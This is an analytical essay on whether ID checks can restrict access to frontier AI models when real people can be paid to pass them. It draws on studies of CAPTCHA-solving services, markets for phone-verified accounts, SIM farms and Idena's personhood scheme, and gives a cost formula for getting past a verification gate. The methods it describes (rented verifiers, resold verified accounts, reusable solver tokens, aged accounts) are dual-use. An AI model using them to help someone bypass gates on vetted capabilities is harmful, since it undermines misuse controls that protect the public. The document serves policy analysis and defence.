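# Can identity checks limit who uses frontier AI models when people can be paid to pass them?

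## What a verification gate checks, and how to price a way past it

Identity verification is how an organisation checks that customers are who they say they are. Banks made it routine under the name "know your customer", or KYC, by establishing a client's legal identity before opening an account. AI policy researchers later borrowed the idea. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed it for the firms that rent out the computing power behind large models, and AI companies have since begun to apply it to their own users. Anthropic, for example, may ask Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which typically takes under five minutes according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A *verification gate* is a check that a person must pass before a company gives them an account or access to a capability.

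A verification gate can let the wrong person in even when nothing is forged. For example, a villager in Sumatra holds a genuine identity card up to a phone and looks into the camera. The document is valid, the face belongs to a living person, and the two match. The villager then hands the account to a trader for cash, and the trader sells it to a stranger. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, retells a similar story from the Chinese social network RedNote, where a trader claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to find willing villagers. Nobody has independently confirmed that any sale followed. The villager here is a *rented human*, a real person paid to pass a verification gate for someone else. The stranger now has a *verified account*, one whose registered holder passed the gate, regardless of who uses it now.

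How much this matters depends on which capabilities the gate protects. Under *tiered access*, a company gives users different capabilities depending on how thoroughly it has checked them, and it reserves the *vetted tier* for those who passed the strictest checks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a version for cybersecurity called "differential access". Developers would promote lower-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones with tools such as stricter KYC, and deny the most dangerous ones by default to all but a few selected defenders. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for security work, which Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. As a company relaxes its models' refusals for vetted users, it relies more on knowing who those users are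 to prevent misuse.

### Four things a gate may establish

"Checking identity" can mean any of four things.

- *Presence*: a human being, and not a program, is taking the check.
- *Legal identity*: that human is a particular person, with a name a court could use.
- *Uniqueness*: that person has no other account. A provider that enforces this by comparing faces, irises or documents has a *one-account rule*.
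- *Continuity*: whoever uses the account next month is the person who passed.

A person can easily have some of these properties without the others. Someone can be present but anonymous, or fully identified but hold five accounts. The villager in Sumatra can be present, identified and unique when checked, but gone by the next morning.

NIST's *Glossary*, from the US government's standards institute, separates identity proofing (establishing who an applicant is) from authentication (showing that whoever logs in controls the password, key or device that belongs to the account). Neither establishes continuity, meaning that the person using the account is still the one who was verified, because proofing happens once and anyone who holds the key can authenticate.

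*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines KYC as verifying both the identity and the intent of a client. An identity check doesn't show intent, but a provider can get some evidence of it by asking for a description of the planned work or by monitoring what the account does afterwards.

### What five common checks show

| Check | Presence | Legal identity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
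|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Once; now weak | No | No | No |
| Phone code | No | No | Weak: extra numbers cost money | Control of a phone only |
| ID document | No | Yes, if genuine and shown by its owner | Only if the provider compares documents across accounts | No |
| Liveness check | Yes, at that moment | Only with a match to an ID photo | Only if the provider compares faces across accounts | Only if repeated |
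| Passkey | Someone unlocked a device | No | No | Control of a key only |

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, typically distorted letters or a grid of pictures, that is easy for people and supposed to be hard for computers. It checks only whether a person is present, and it no longer does that well. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in reCAPTCHA v2, a widely used version, in no more attempts than a person needs.

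A phone code, the short number a service sends by text message, shows that the person signing up controls a particular phone. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* accepts that families share phones and advises providers against barring several people from registering the same one, though providers may cap the number of accounts per device to limit large-scale fraud. A phone number is therefore poor evidence that each account belongs to a different person, and requiring a phone code mainly adds a small cost to each additional account. *Personhood credentials* (2024) likewise argues that email addresses and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that their holder is a different person from the other users.

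ID documents are the usual evidence of legal identity. The provider must establish that the document is authentic and then that the applicant is its rightful owner. A picture of a passport helps only with the first. People sell photographs of themselves holding up their passports, as *Personhood credentials* points out, and AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person with a supposed driving licence.

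The *liveness check* is meant to close that gap. Software analyses anatomical features or voluntary and involuntary reactions to test whether the face before the camera belongs to a living person who is present at that moment. Providers usually also compare the live face with the photograph on the document. Attackers can cheat the liveness check in two broad ways. In a *presentation attack*, they show the camera something other than a live face, such as a photo, a screen or a mask. In an *injection attack*, they bypass the camera and feed false video directly into the verification software.

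A *passkey* is a cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device creates a separate pair of keys for each website. At login, the site sends a fresh random value, the device returns a signature that only the private key could have made, and the site checks the signature. Neither a fake website nor an eavesdropper can capture anything reusable. This protects account holders from thieves but does little to stop them from giving their accounts away. Many passkeys can be copied between devices, some products encourage sharing them, and NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* acknowledges that a determined user can share an authenticator of any type. The fingerprint doesn't help either, because the device checks it locally and the website receives only confirmation that someone unlocked the passkey.

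### A true answer to the wrong question

Presentation and injection attacks deceive the provider about who is in front of the camera. The liveness check tests whether a living person is present, and the document check tests whether that person owns the document. Someone paid to verify with their own document passes both without faking anything. But the provider needs to know who will send requests to the model afterward, and neither check establishes this.

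Better liveness detection therefore does not solve the problem. A detector that caught every mask and deepfake would still pass the villager. It would be worth having anyway, because attackers who now use cheap fakes would have to pay a person instead, but it could not raise the cost of getting past the check above the price of a willing person.

Persona, the company that handles Anthropic's checks, analysed more than 27 million selfies that businesses in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. Antipov reports that presentation attacks made up 86.2% of them, and that 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated imagery. These figures cover only rejected selfies. Someone paid to take the check with a genuine document gives the software no reason to reject the selfie, so the data don't measure how common the practice is.

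The standard catalogue of threats, NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, has a similar gap. It lists seven kinds of attack on identity proofing, including forged evidence, stolen identities and injected video. The closest to the Sumatran scene is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a legitimate applicant into completing the process under false pretences. The remedies include training staff to notice coercion or distress. Neither the description nor the training covers a villager who understands the bargain and is happy to take the money, because that villager has not been tricked and shows no distress.

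KYC also leaves a record, which is a large part of its value in banking because investigators can trace a suspicious payment to a name. Here the name on record is the villager's. Investigators may still reach the trader if the villager talks, but the record does not include the buyer's name.

Uniqueness and continuity checks seem like the natural fix, and *Personhood credentials* calls for both: one credential per person from each issuer, with expiry or regular re-authentication to limit theft and transfer. Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tried something close to this for almost three years. It gave each verified human one account and paid rewards to the holders. Every one to three weeks, everybody had to solve a set of puzzles at the same scheduled time, so hardly anyone could take the test twice. Each account also held a locked deposit that the original owner could withdraw,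 destroying the account, which made buying one outright risky.

*The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that no bots passed Idena's puzzles in the period it examined. But operators, whom the paper calls puppeteers, held the secret keys to accounts and, at best, paid the verified humans to prove themselves again each round. The reward for a round was as low as $2 to $14. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts. Nikulin, a founder of Idena, is documenting how the project went wrong, and I see no reason to discount the findings.

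Idena's repeated checks therefore did make outright sale unattractive, and replaced it with an ongoing wage. That wage is a cost to the buyer, and the useful question is how large it is.

### The cost per user per day

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, put the matter in these terms in 2010. Once people will solve CAPTCHAs for pay, they argued, the security of a CAPTCHA comes down to the market price of a solution set against the value of whatever it protects. The same reasoning carries over to any gate that a rented human can pass. It takes four quantities:

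- *p*, the *price per pass*: what a buyer pays for one successful passage of the gate, usually in the form of an account;
- *s*, the share of bought accounts that work when the buyer receives them;
- *L*, the *account life*: how many days a working account lasts, on average, before the provider closes it;
- *k*, the number of users who share it.

If only a share *s* of accounts work, a buyer goes through 1/*s* of them on average to get a good one, so a working account really costs *p*/*s*. Spread that over *L* days and *k* people, and the result is

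**cost per user per day = p / (s × L × k)**

In an invented example, an account costs $50, 80% of such accounts work, and a working one lasts 30 days. One user pays 50 / (0.8 × 30 × 1), or $2.08 a day. If ten people share the account, each pays $0.21 a day.

The formula covers only the cost of getting past the gate, not the subscription or usage fees that an honest customer would also pay. If a seller replaces dead accounts for free, *s* is effectively 1 and the cost of the guarantee is included in a higher *p*. Because the quantities multiply, a provider that halves account life raises the buyer's costs as much as one that doubles the price per pass. In the invented example, closing accounts after one day instead of thirty would raise a lone user's cost to $62.50 a day.

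Sharing an account can also shorten its life. Ten people produce more traffic, at odder hours, than one person, so the provider may notice sooner. If sharing among ten cut the life of the $50 account from 30 days to three, the cost per person would return to $2.08 a day. Sharing lowers that cost only if *k* grows by a larger factor than *L* shrinks.

If the provider demands a new selfie every *T* days and the rented human charges *f* for each one, the daily cost per user gains a second term, *f* / (*T* × *k*). A $5 fee every two weeks, again an invented figure, adds 36 cents a day for one user and under four cents each for ten. Repeated checks may have a larger effect by shortening the life of accounts, because a trader who met a villager once, 1,500 kilometres from home, may be unable to get another selfie from that person.

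### When a gate deters

A gate deters a buyer when the cost per day plus the risk of being caught exceeds what access is worth to that buyer over the next best option. The risk includes consequences such as prosecution or exposure of what the buyer was doing, but not loss of the account, which is already counted in *L*. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that adversaries can turn to open models just behind the frontier. If such a model would serve a buyer nearly as well, even a modest price may deter them from buying a verified account. The result for a given gate depends on the buyer, since a hobbyist and a criminal group may face the same $2.08 and value access very differently.

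*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, an undated post about systems such as Idena, applies the same test to someone collecting many identities. An attacker compares the value of holding *n* extra identities with the cost of getting them, and acquires the number that gives the largest profit. The post puts the cost at roughly $20 to $100 each, based on the author's guesses about what people would charge. More importantly, it claims that every new service that relies on an identity system makes a false identity in that system more valuable, while the wage of the person who supplies it stays the same, so the value eventually exceeds the cost.

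The argument applies closely to AI models. A more capable model is worth more to everyone who wants it, including the people the gate is meant to stop, but its release doesn't raise the price a villager will accept to look into a camera. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the thousandth identity costs no more than the first. If the gate enforces a limit of one account per person, each person can sell only once and loses their own access by selling. Porcelli similarly concludes that a system cannot tell a rented proof of personhood from one its owner has lent to a program, but can cap how many each person has to rent out. Bulk buyers would then run out of the cheapest sellers and have to pay others more. How soon that happens depends on how many people are willing to sell, and at what price.

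## CAPTCHA solving: paid workers at about a dollar per thousand

Researchers have measured both the price of having a CAPTCHA solved and the supply of people willing to do it for pay. A CAPTCHA establishes only that a human is present, so almost anyone with an internet connection can solve one for somebody else. The trade goes back at least to September 2006, when an employer advertised for a full-time CAPTCHA solver and drew bids of about $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 the process was standard. When a customer's program, often one that registers email accounts in bulk, encounters a CAPTCHA, it forwards the picture to a retail service. The service shows the picture to a worker, who types in the answer, and the program receives it within seconds.

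### Both sides of the counter

Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade as both customers and workers. In autumn 2009 they opened accounts at eight retail services and, over about five months, sent each one a CAPTCHA every five minutes. The CAPTCHAs came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, and the researchers never used the answers to enter the sites. They signed up as workers with two job sites that supplied labour to two of the retailers. To avoid solving puzzles for spammers themselves, they bought each answer from the same service and submitted it. They also interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E.

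List prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and two of the eight services closed during the study, probably because others undercut them. Job advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, and some workers earned $0.50. Solving takes no skill, so employers could recruit wherever labour was cheapest, and they moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Retail prices fell after wages did, commonly to $2 and sometimes to $1. The services that still charged $7 or $20 mostly had deals with the makers of spam programs, but an independent programmer wrote a plug-in that let users of one program switch to a service charging less than a tenth as much. Despite the fall in prices, Mr. E kept about half his revenue as profit.

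The services' median answer took 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20, well inside the time most sites allow. At seven of the eight services, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct. The researchers counted the services' most common answer as the right one, a rule that failed about 8% of the time when they checked a sample by hand. Errors and delays raise the price of each useful answer, just as dead accounts raise the price in the formula *p*/*s*. If a service charges $2 per thousand and only 70% of its answers are both right and on time, a thousand useful answers cost $2.86.

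To measure capacity, the researchers sent bursts of puzzles and increased the load until a service began to refuse work. The largest service solved 27 to 41 a second and refused hardly any, even with 1,536 requests open at once, where the researchers stopped to save money. At 10 to 13 seconds per puzzle, that rate implies at least 400 to 500 people working at once. Two smaller services solved about 15 a second, which implies 130 to 200 workers each. Customers could also pay to jump the queue. During a busy hour, one service solved eight puzzles a second when the researchers bid $2 per thousand, and 18 a second minutes later when they bid $5.

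To locate the workers, the researchers submitted CAPTCHAs they had designed themselves. In one set, each CAPTCHA showed three digits spelled out in one of 21 languages, and workers had to type the numerals. Across six services, workers got 39% of the English puzzles right and 35% of those in simplified Chinese, but only 6% of the German ones. In another set, the researchers asked for the current time. Many workers retyped the question, but of the 1,583 who gave a recognisable time, 78% were in the time zone that covers China and 6% were in India's.

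One job site paid workers between $0.50 and a little over $0.75 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and the other paid $1. The lower-paying site published a list of its top hundred earners, who averaged $106.31 a month at the start of December 2009. A month later, after the site cut its bonuses, the average was $47.32. Those sums roughly match the pay of low-income textile workers in Asia.

A new kind of CAPTCHA held the solving services back for only a few weeks, though solutions then cost more and were less often correct. The researchers built a version of Asirra, which asks users to find the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs, and sent it to the services unannounced every three minutes for 12 days. Workers at the most expensive service solved 39.9% and improved during the test. The next best service solved 20.4%, and most of the others stayed below 7%. During the test, about five weeks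 after Microsoft had put Asirra on a live site, another retailer began selling Asirra solutions by name at $4 per thousand, double its usual price. Its workers got 46.5% right, in a median of 39 seconds.

### What a tenth of a cent can deter

Motoyama and colleagues proposed comparing the price of solving a CAPTCHA with the value of what it protects, and used email spam as their example. An earlier study had estimated that pharmaceutical spam earned about $0.00001 per message. If solving the CAPTCHA on a new webmail account costs $0.001, the spammer has to send about 100 messages to recover that cost. If the email provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money, even though the CAPTCHA didn't stop them from opening it. The revenue figure comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam, so the true break-even point could be far from 100.

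The paper therefore concludes that CAPTCHAs do not stop a determined customer, who could buy a million solutions for $1,000, but do make some abuse unprofitable, such as posting advertisements on a blog that hardly anyone reads. They also let a site save its more expensive defences, such as phone codes, for accounts approaching the break-even point. As solutions get cheaper, the site has to use those defences earlier.

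A price like this screens out attackers who make little money from each account, whatever their intentions, but not those who make more. Mr. E had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of his traffic.

CAPTCHAs also take up honest users' time. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (2025), timed more than 3,600 people at a Californian university. They estimated that people worldwide had spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, time worth at least $6.1 billion in wages. That is about 1.2 cents per session, several times what an attacker pays a solving service. They concluded that reCAPTCHA v2 offers "practically no security" and that sites should drop it. The per-session comparison somewhat understates the burden on spammers, because a spammer needs thousands of passes while a student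 opening an account needs one. Still, a site can't make the puzzle much slower for the spammer's workers to solve without doing the same to its visitors, whose time is worth more.

### Prices and attacks since 2023

The job sites also show what customers do with the solutions. For *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues ran four worker accounts at two services for 92 days in 2023, altering the jobs so that they solved no CAPTCHAs for customers. They logged 425,257 requests against 1,417 sites. More than half targeted Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Other customers wanted concert tickets to resell, visa appointments, payouts from lawsuits, or data from the websites of 20 US states. Four accounts receive only a small share of the jobs, so the whole market must be much larger. Groups that try stolen passwords on many sites are also customers. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues,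 2026) cites an industry analysis of 22 such groups, in which 65% of attacks used solving services together with rented home internet connections.

By 2023 most large sites had replaced distorted text with picture grids or checks on visitors' behavior, yet Nguyen and colleagues found solving services charging $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs, close to the price in 2010. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) gives the same range and a reason the redesigns didn't raise prices. When someone passes, the CAPTCHA provider issues a token that isn't tied to the computer that will use it. A worker can therefore solve the CAPTCHA, and a program can use the token to enter the site seconds later.

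*How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared five services and found that prices rose with difficulty. Text puzzles cost $0.40 to $1.39 per thousand, and FunCaptcha, which requires some logic and spatial imagination, cost $2 to $3.99. Three of the five services listed a price for FunCaptcha but returned "unsolvable" for every puzzle, so tests are a better guide than price lists. One service reported paying its workers $0.26 per thousand text puzzles and $1 per thousand picture puzzles.

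In the most recent test, Ousat and colleagues tried seven services on login pages they had built, with 100 attempts per service on each type of check. They counted an attempt as a success only when the CAPTCHA provider's server accepted the token. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier tests.

| | 2010 study | 2023 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services tested | 8 | 5 | 7 |
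| Price per thousand | $1–$20 | $0.40–$3.99 | $0.10–$5.00 |
| Time per answer | 14 seconds (median) | 20–40 seconds for picture puzzles | 7–132 seconds for reCAPTCHA v2, depending on the service |
| Success | 86–89% at most services | About 90% in most cases | 100% on reCAPTCHA v2; 58% and 100% on hard hCaptcha; 0–63% on reCAPTCHA v3 |
| Worker's pay per thousand | $0.50–$1 | $0.26 text, $1 pictures | Not measured |

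Fewer services take on hard puzzles. Only two of the seven would attempt hCaptcha, a rival to reCAPTCHA, and one of them failed 42% of the time on hCaptcha's harder setting. But those two charged at most $2.99 per thousand, so a difficult puzzle still costs an attacker well under a cent.

The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle and instead scores each visitor between 0 and 1. Their average success rate was 23%, and three of them never reached the default pass mark. Passes can still be cheap. A service that charges $2.99 per thousand and succeeds 26% of the time delivers them for a little over a cent each, even if customers pay for the failures. The low success rates matter more because they show a limit on what the services can sell. A worker elsewhere can solve a puzzle for a visitor, since the answer is the same whoever gives it, but can't supply the visitor's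 history, which the score depends on.

Attackers can get a history in other ways. In the researchers' tests, reCAPTCHA v3 accepted AI agents when they used a long-used Google account and rejected them when they used a new one. The same long-used account worked repeatedly. When a site switches from puzzles to scores, as many have, attackers therefore pay a larger amount once for a long-used account instead of a small amount for every attempt.

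### How far software has replaced the workers

In 2010, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs cost less than using software. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time." Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a program able to solve 30% of one site's CAPTCHAs would cost $10,000 to write. If workers charged $0.50 per thousand, the program would have to make 65 million attempts before it became cheaper, and the site would change its CAPTCHA long before then.

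That calculation depended on programs being expensive to write and quickly outdated, and neither is still true for common puzzles. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) described software about as accurate as five human services and more than 3.5 times as fast as the quickest of them. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people solved CAPTCHAs with 50% to 85% accuracy, well below bots. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that freely available models, which can run on an ordinary computer with no fee per puzzle, passed 92.6% of live reCAPTCHA sessions. The solver in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) passed all 100 of its live reCAPTCHA v2 sessions.

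That solver also removes the defender's old advantage of being able to change the puzzle. According to the abstract reprinted in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026), a small, fast program handles familiar puzzles and passes unfamiliar ones to a larger AI model. The larger model's answers then train the small program, which typically learns a new category after one or two encounters. In a simulated year in which the defender altered the images every month to defeat the small program, the solver recovered every time. Human workers, by contrast, took weeks to get used to Asirra puzzles and still got more than half of them wrong.

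General-purpose AI models are less economical, and renting a large one by the call could easily cost more than paying a person. *COGNITION* (2025) put the cost of a successful solve at under ten cents for puzzle types these models handle well, and 10 to 100 times more for six hard types. Ten cents is 25 times what a human service charges at $4 per thousand. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), special training raised one open model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%, while two leading general models scored 57% and 60%.

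AI models have continued to fail at some puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presented designs that people solved 98.8% of the time, in an average of 31 seconds. The best models of early 2026 mostly failed them, some after more than an hour on a single puzzle. Stronger models have come out since, but in September 2026 *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relayed an account of a Claude model failing to find the odd shape out. The model, which was powerful enough that Anthropic restricted access to it, had not settled on an answer when the puzzle expired. A single transcript doesn't give a failure rate, but it suggests that a generally capable model can still be poor at CAPTCHAs.

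Some services advertise human workers and others advertise software, but customers see only the answers, so the evidence on how many workers remain is indirect. The speed, steadiness and low prices of one service convinced Jin and colleagues that it ran entirely on software, as it advertised. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on most types of CAPTCHA. The other four services they studied advertised human solvers. In the 2026 test, three of the seven services answered reCAPTCHA v2 in 7 to 14 seconds, which suggests software. The other four took 49 to 132 seconds, which fits either people or software driving a real browser. At the lowest price in that test, ten cents per thousand, someone solving 600 puzzles an hour would bring in six cents before the service took its share, so software probably does that work. Human solvers most likely still work on new or hard puzzles, while software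 solves the easy ones for less than a person would be paid.

### A worker who can pass again and again

Even fast workers earn little. An employee of the security company F5 took a job at one solving service and earned about $0.0004 per puzzle. F5's *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA* calculates that a worker who spends six seconds on each puzzle could solve 4,800 in an eight-hour day and earn $1.92. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the operators of one job site told recruits the real earnings came from assembling many workers under one account.

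One worker can pass as a new visitor 4,800 times in a day, and do the same the next day, because the site doesn't check who solved each CAPTCHA. At that pace, 209 workers could supply a million passes in a day, whereas a system that compared faces and allowed each person only one account would require a million different people.

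## Phone-verified accounts and click farms

Many platforms require a code sent to a phone number to open an account, and they limit how many accounts each number can open. An account opened this way is a *phone-verified account*. Anyone who wants thousands of them needs a large supply of phone numbers, which phone companies usually charge for. CAPTCHAs don't allow a similar limit because a website can't count the people who solve them.

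### Hiring people to open accounts

The classified-ads site Craigslist introduced phone codes for its erotic services section in March 2008 and extended them to other sections that May. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) studied the demand for accounts on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them. They collected 842,199 job posts from February 2004 to April 2011 and trained software to sort them by type. The software classified 6,249 as jobs to open ordinary accounts and 3,120 as jobs to open phone-verified ones. About two-thirds of the jobs for phone-verified accounts named Craigslist.

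By the end of 2008, employers offered about $4 for a phone-verified Craigslist account. The price then settled around $2, rose above $5 in October 2009 and stayed between $2 and $3 through 2010. These figures are offers rather than final payments, and the researchers could extract a price from only about a tenth of all job posts. But when they advertised for Craigslist accounts themselves, the four freelancers who named a price asked for $3 to $6. By comparison, an ordinary Hotmail account cost less than a cent.

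Phone codes had a much smaller effect on Gmail than on Craigslist. After Google introduced them, the price of Gmail accounts rose to ten times that of other webmail accounts, but shops still sold phone-verified Gmail accounts for about 25 cents, a tenth or less of the Craigslist price. Both companies used the same check, so the gap more likely came from how strictly each limited which numbers it accepted and how often people could reuse them.

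The higher price of phone-verified accounts did not end the spam on Craigslist. Employers kept posting more jobs for placing advertisements there, and the price they offered per advertisement nearly quadrupled within a year. Freelancers who answered the researchers' job post asked for 40 to 65 cents per advertisement. At 60 cents each, five advertisements would pay for a $2.50 account, if Craigslist left it open long enough to post them.

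The researchers also bought ordinary webmail accounts to see what customers received. One shop charged $20 per hundred. Its owner was hiring freelancers to open similar accounts for $10 to $20 per *thousand*, so most of the price went to the middleman. In a larger test, eight freelancers each delivered a batch that was supposed to contain thousands of accounts. More than 95% of the accounts worked in five batches, and about 76% worked in two. The eighth freelancer had pasted the same 508 accounts repeatedly to fill the order, and fewer than 16% of those worked. That freelancer had a customer rating of 9.6 out of 10, so a buyer could hardly have predicted what share of the accounts would work.

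Freelancers who bid on at least one job of this kind placed 70% to 80% of their other bids on legitimate work such as web design, so most were not professional criminals. India had the most freelancers, at 39%, followed by the United States, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Of the employers, 41% were American.

### Free numbers at Google

Phone verification makes accounts expensive only if phone numbers cost money. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed what happens when numbers are free. Over ten months, the researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts, and they examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants charged $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified Google accounts, compared with $8 for Yahoo and $5 for the Russian provider Mail.ru. Phone-verified accounts in general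 cost 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones.

The researchers began with 2,217 accounts from seven merchants. Every account worked, and delivery took one or two days. Google closed 68% of them within a month. If it closed them at a steady rate, the average account lasted about 26 days, which puts the cost per user per day between a third of a cent and two cents.

Some merchants got their phone numbers from free internet telephone services, whose numbers work without a SIM card. Merchants who combined several of these services could turn one solved CAPTCHA into 25 Google accounts. This method no longer works, but from October to January it produced 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. Account prices fell by 30% to 40%, although merchants who charged more than $150 per thousand accounts kept their prices steady.

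In January Google blocked the numbers that anyone could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also allowed only one account per number from other internet phone services it knew of and from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices returned to their earlier level. The study shows only that this coincided with Google's changes, but a second purchase supports a link. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts, and just 12% used numbers from an internet carrier that had previously supplied 80%. Some merchants were running into the new limits, while others had found internet phone services Google hadn't seen before.

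Google could not refuse every phone company that merchants used. Most registrations through the worst internet carrier were abusive, but for the next seven companies, which included large mobile networks in India and Indonesia, between 91% and 99% of registrations came from honest users. Banning those seven would have locked out far more honest users than abusers.

Limiting how many accounts one phone number can open does less harm to honest users and still raises costs. SIM cards sold in bulk for 14 to 42 cents each, so when one number could open five accounts, the SIM added roughly 3 to 8 cents to the cost of each. With a limit of one account per number, each account bears the full price of a SIM. Buyers could also pay people who already had phones, bidding about 20 cents per text message for sellers to list their numbers and reply with the codes. Thomas and colleagues noted that the mobile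 numbers came from the same places as the people who solve CAPTCHAs for pay.

Google had tightened its limits on phone verification by 2019, when Xie, Wang and colleagues tested them in *Exploring the Insecurity of Google Account Registration Protocol via Model Checking*. Google refused numbers from the online telephone providers they tried, and let each mobile number pass verification at most twice a day and ten times in total. Sellers asked up to $4.50 for a phone-verified account, nine times the highest price in the 2014 study, and accounts verified with American numbers cost eight times as much as those verified with foreign numbers. The two studies covered different sellers, so tighter limits may explain only part of the rise.

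Some numbers are still free to use, because public websites display every text message that arrives at a set of shared numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) collected more than 70 million messages to 17,141 such numbers in a year. Capping the accounts per number gives a platform some protection, because strangers soon use up each shared number's allowance. But a cap doesn't ensure that people verify with their own number. Google's *Verify your account* advises users whose number has reached its limit to borrow one from a friend or relative.

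### The price of a single code

Sellers once registered accounts themselves and then sold them. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* describes a newer service that sells only the verification code. The customer starts registering an account with a phone number supplied by the seller, who then passes on the code sent to that number so the customer can finish. Many of the numbers come from *SIM farms*, rooms of equipment that hold thousands of SIM cards and receive their messages.

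Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge presented the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). The index records the daily price of a phone verification code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the index's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. For each combination of platform and country, a program collects the price and the number of codes in stock at several of these sellers. The average gives more weight to sellers with more stock. These are asking prices, and a code doesn't always produce a working account.

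In the year to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 for phone numbers from Japan, $3.24 for Australia, $0.26 for the United States, $0.10 for Britain and $0.08 for Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID, though the averages don't show how much each contributes.

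A platform benefits from Japan's high prices only if buyers care whether the number is Japanese. On Facebook they don't, since an account with a Russian number can post about an American election and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, which reveals the country. Verification codes cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn.

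Prices before elections follow the same pattern. The team examined eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns were buying local accounts, but the index records prices and stock, not buyers, so it cannot confirm this.

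Verification codes are cheap partly because each platform sets its own limit on how many accounts a SIM card can verify. A card that has reached the limit on one platform can still be used to open accounts on hundreds of others. Dek explains that sellers recover the cost of the card from codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the many smaller platforms. A company that starts requiring a phone number therefore raises the cost of a fake account by only a fraction of the price of a SIM card.

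The index covers OpenAI, which its methodology groups with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. Neither the methodology nor the university's summary gives a price for an OpenAI code or mentions Anthropic. Such a code would give access only to what OpenAI offers anyone with a phone number, not to a vetted tier. It could still help someone who wants many ordinary accounts, for instance for distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

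Sellers differ in how often their codes work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers, which companies buy in bulk, are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies the provider, and many platforms now block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell from a consumer's. If both sellers charged the American average of $0.26 and kept the money when a code failed, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. Blocking recognisable virtual numbers pushes buyers towards physical SIM cards, which cost the seller more.

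### Laws against SIM farms

Platforms can refuse phone numbers, but only governments can control who gets a SIM card. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. That December, the University of Cambridge researchers said their index could track the law's effects once it was implemented, but they reported none. Their average British price of ten cents covers a period mostly before the law passed, so it can't show whether the law worked.

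Russia is an early example of a country where sellers had suspended sales of verification codes for local numbers, as of September 2025, after a ban on registering accounts for others. Sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. A national law can apparently shrink the supply of that country's numbers, which protects platforms where a number's country matters. It does much less for platforms that accept numbers from anywhere, because buyers can switch to the next cheapest country.

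### Who works for a click farm

A *click farm* is a business that sells activity on social media, such as likes, followers, views and comments. Customers range from individuals to companies and states, according to NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga. In 2019 the centre estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes.

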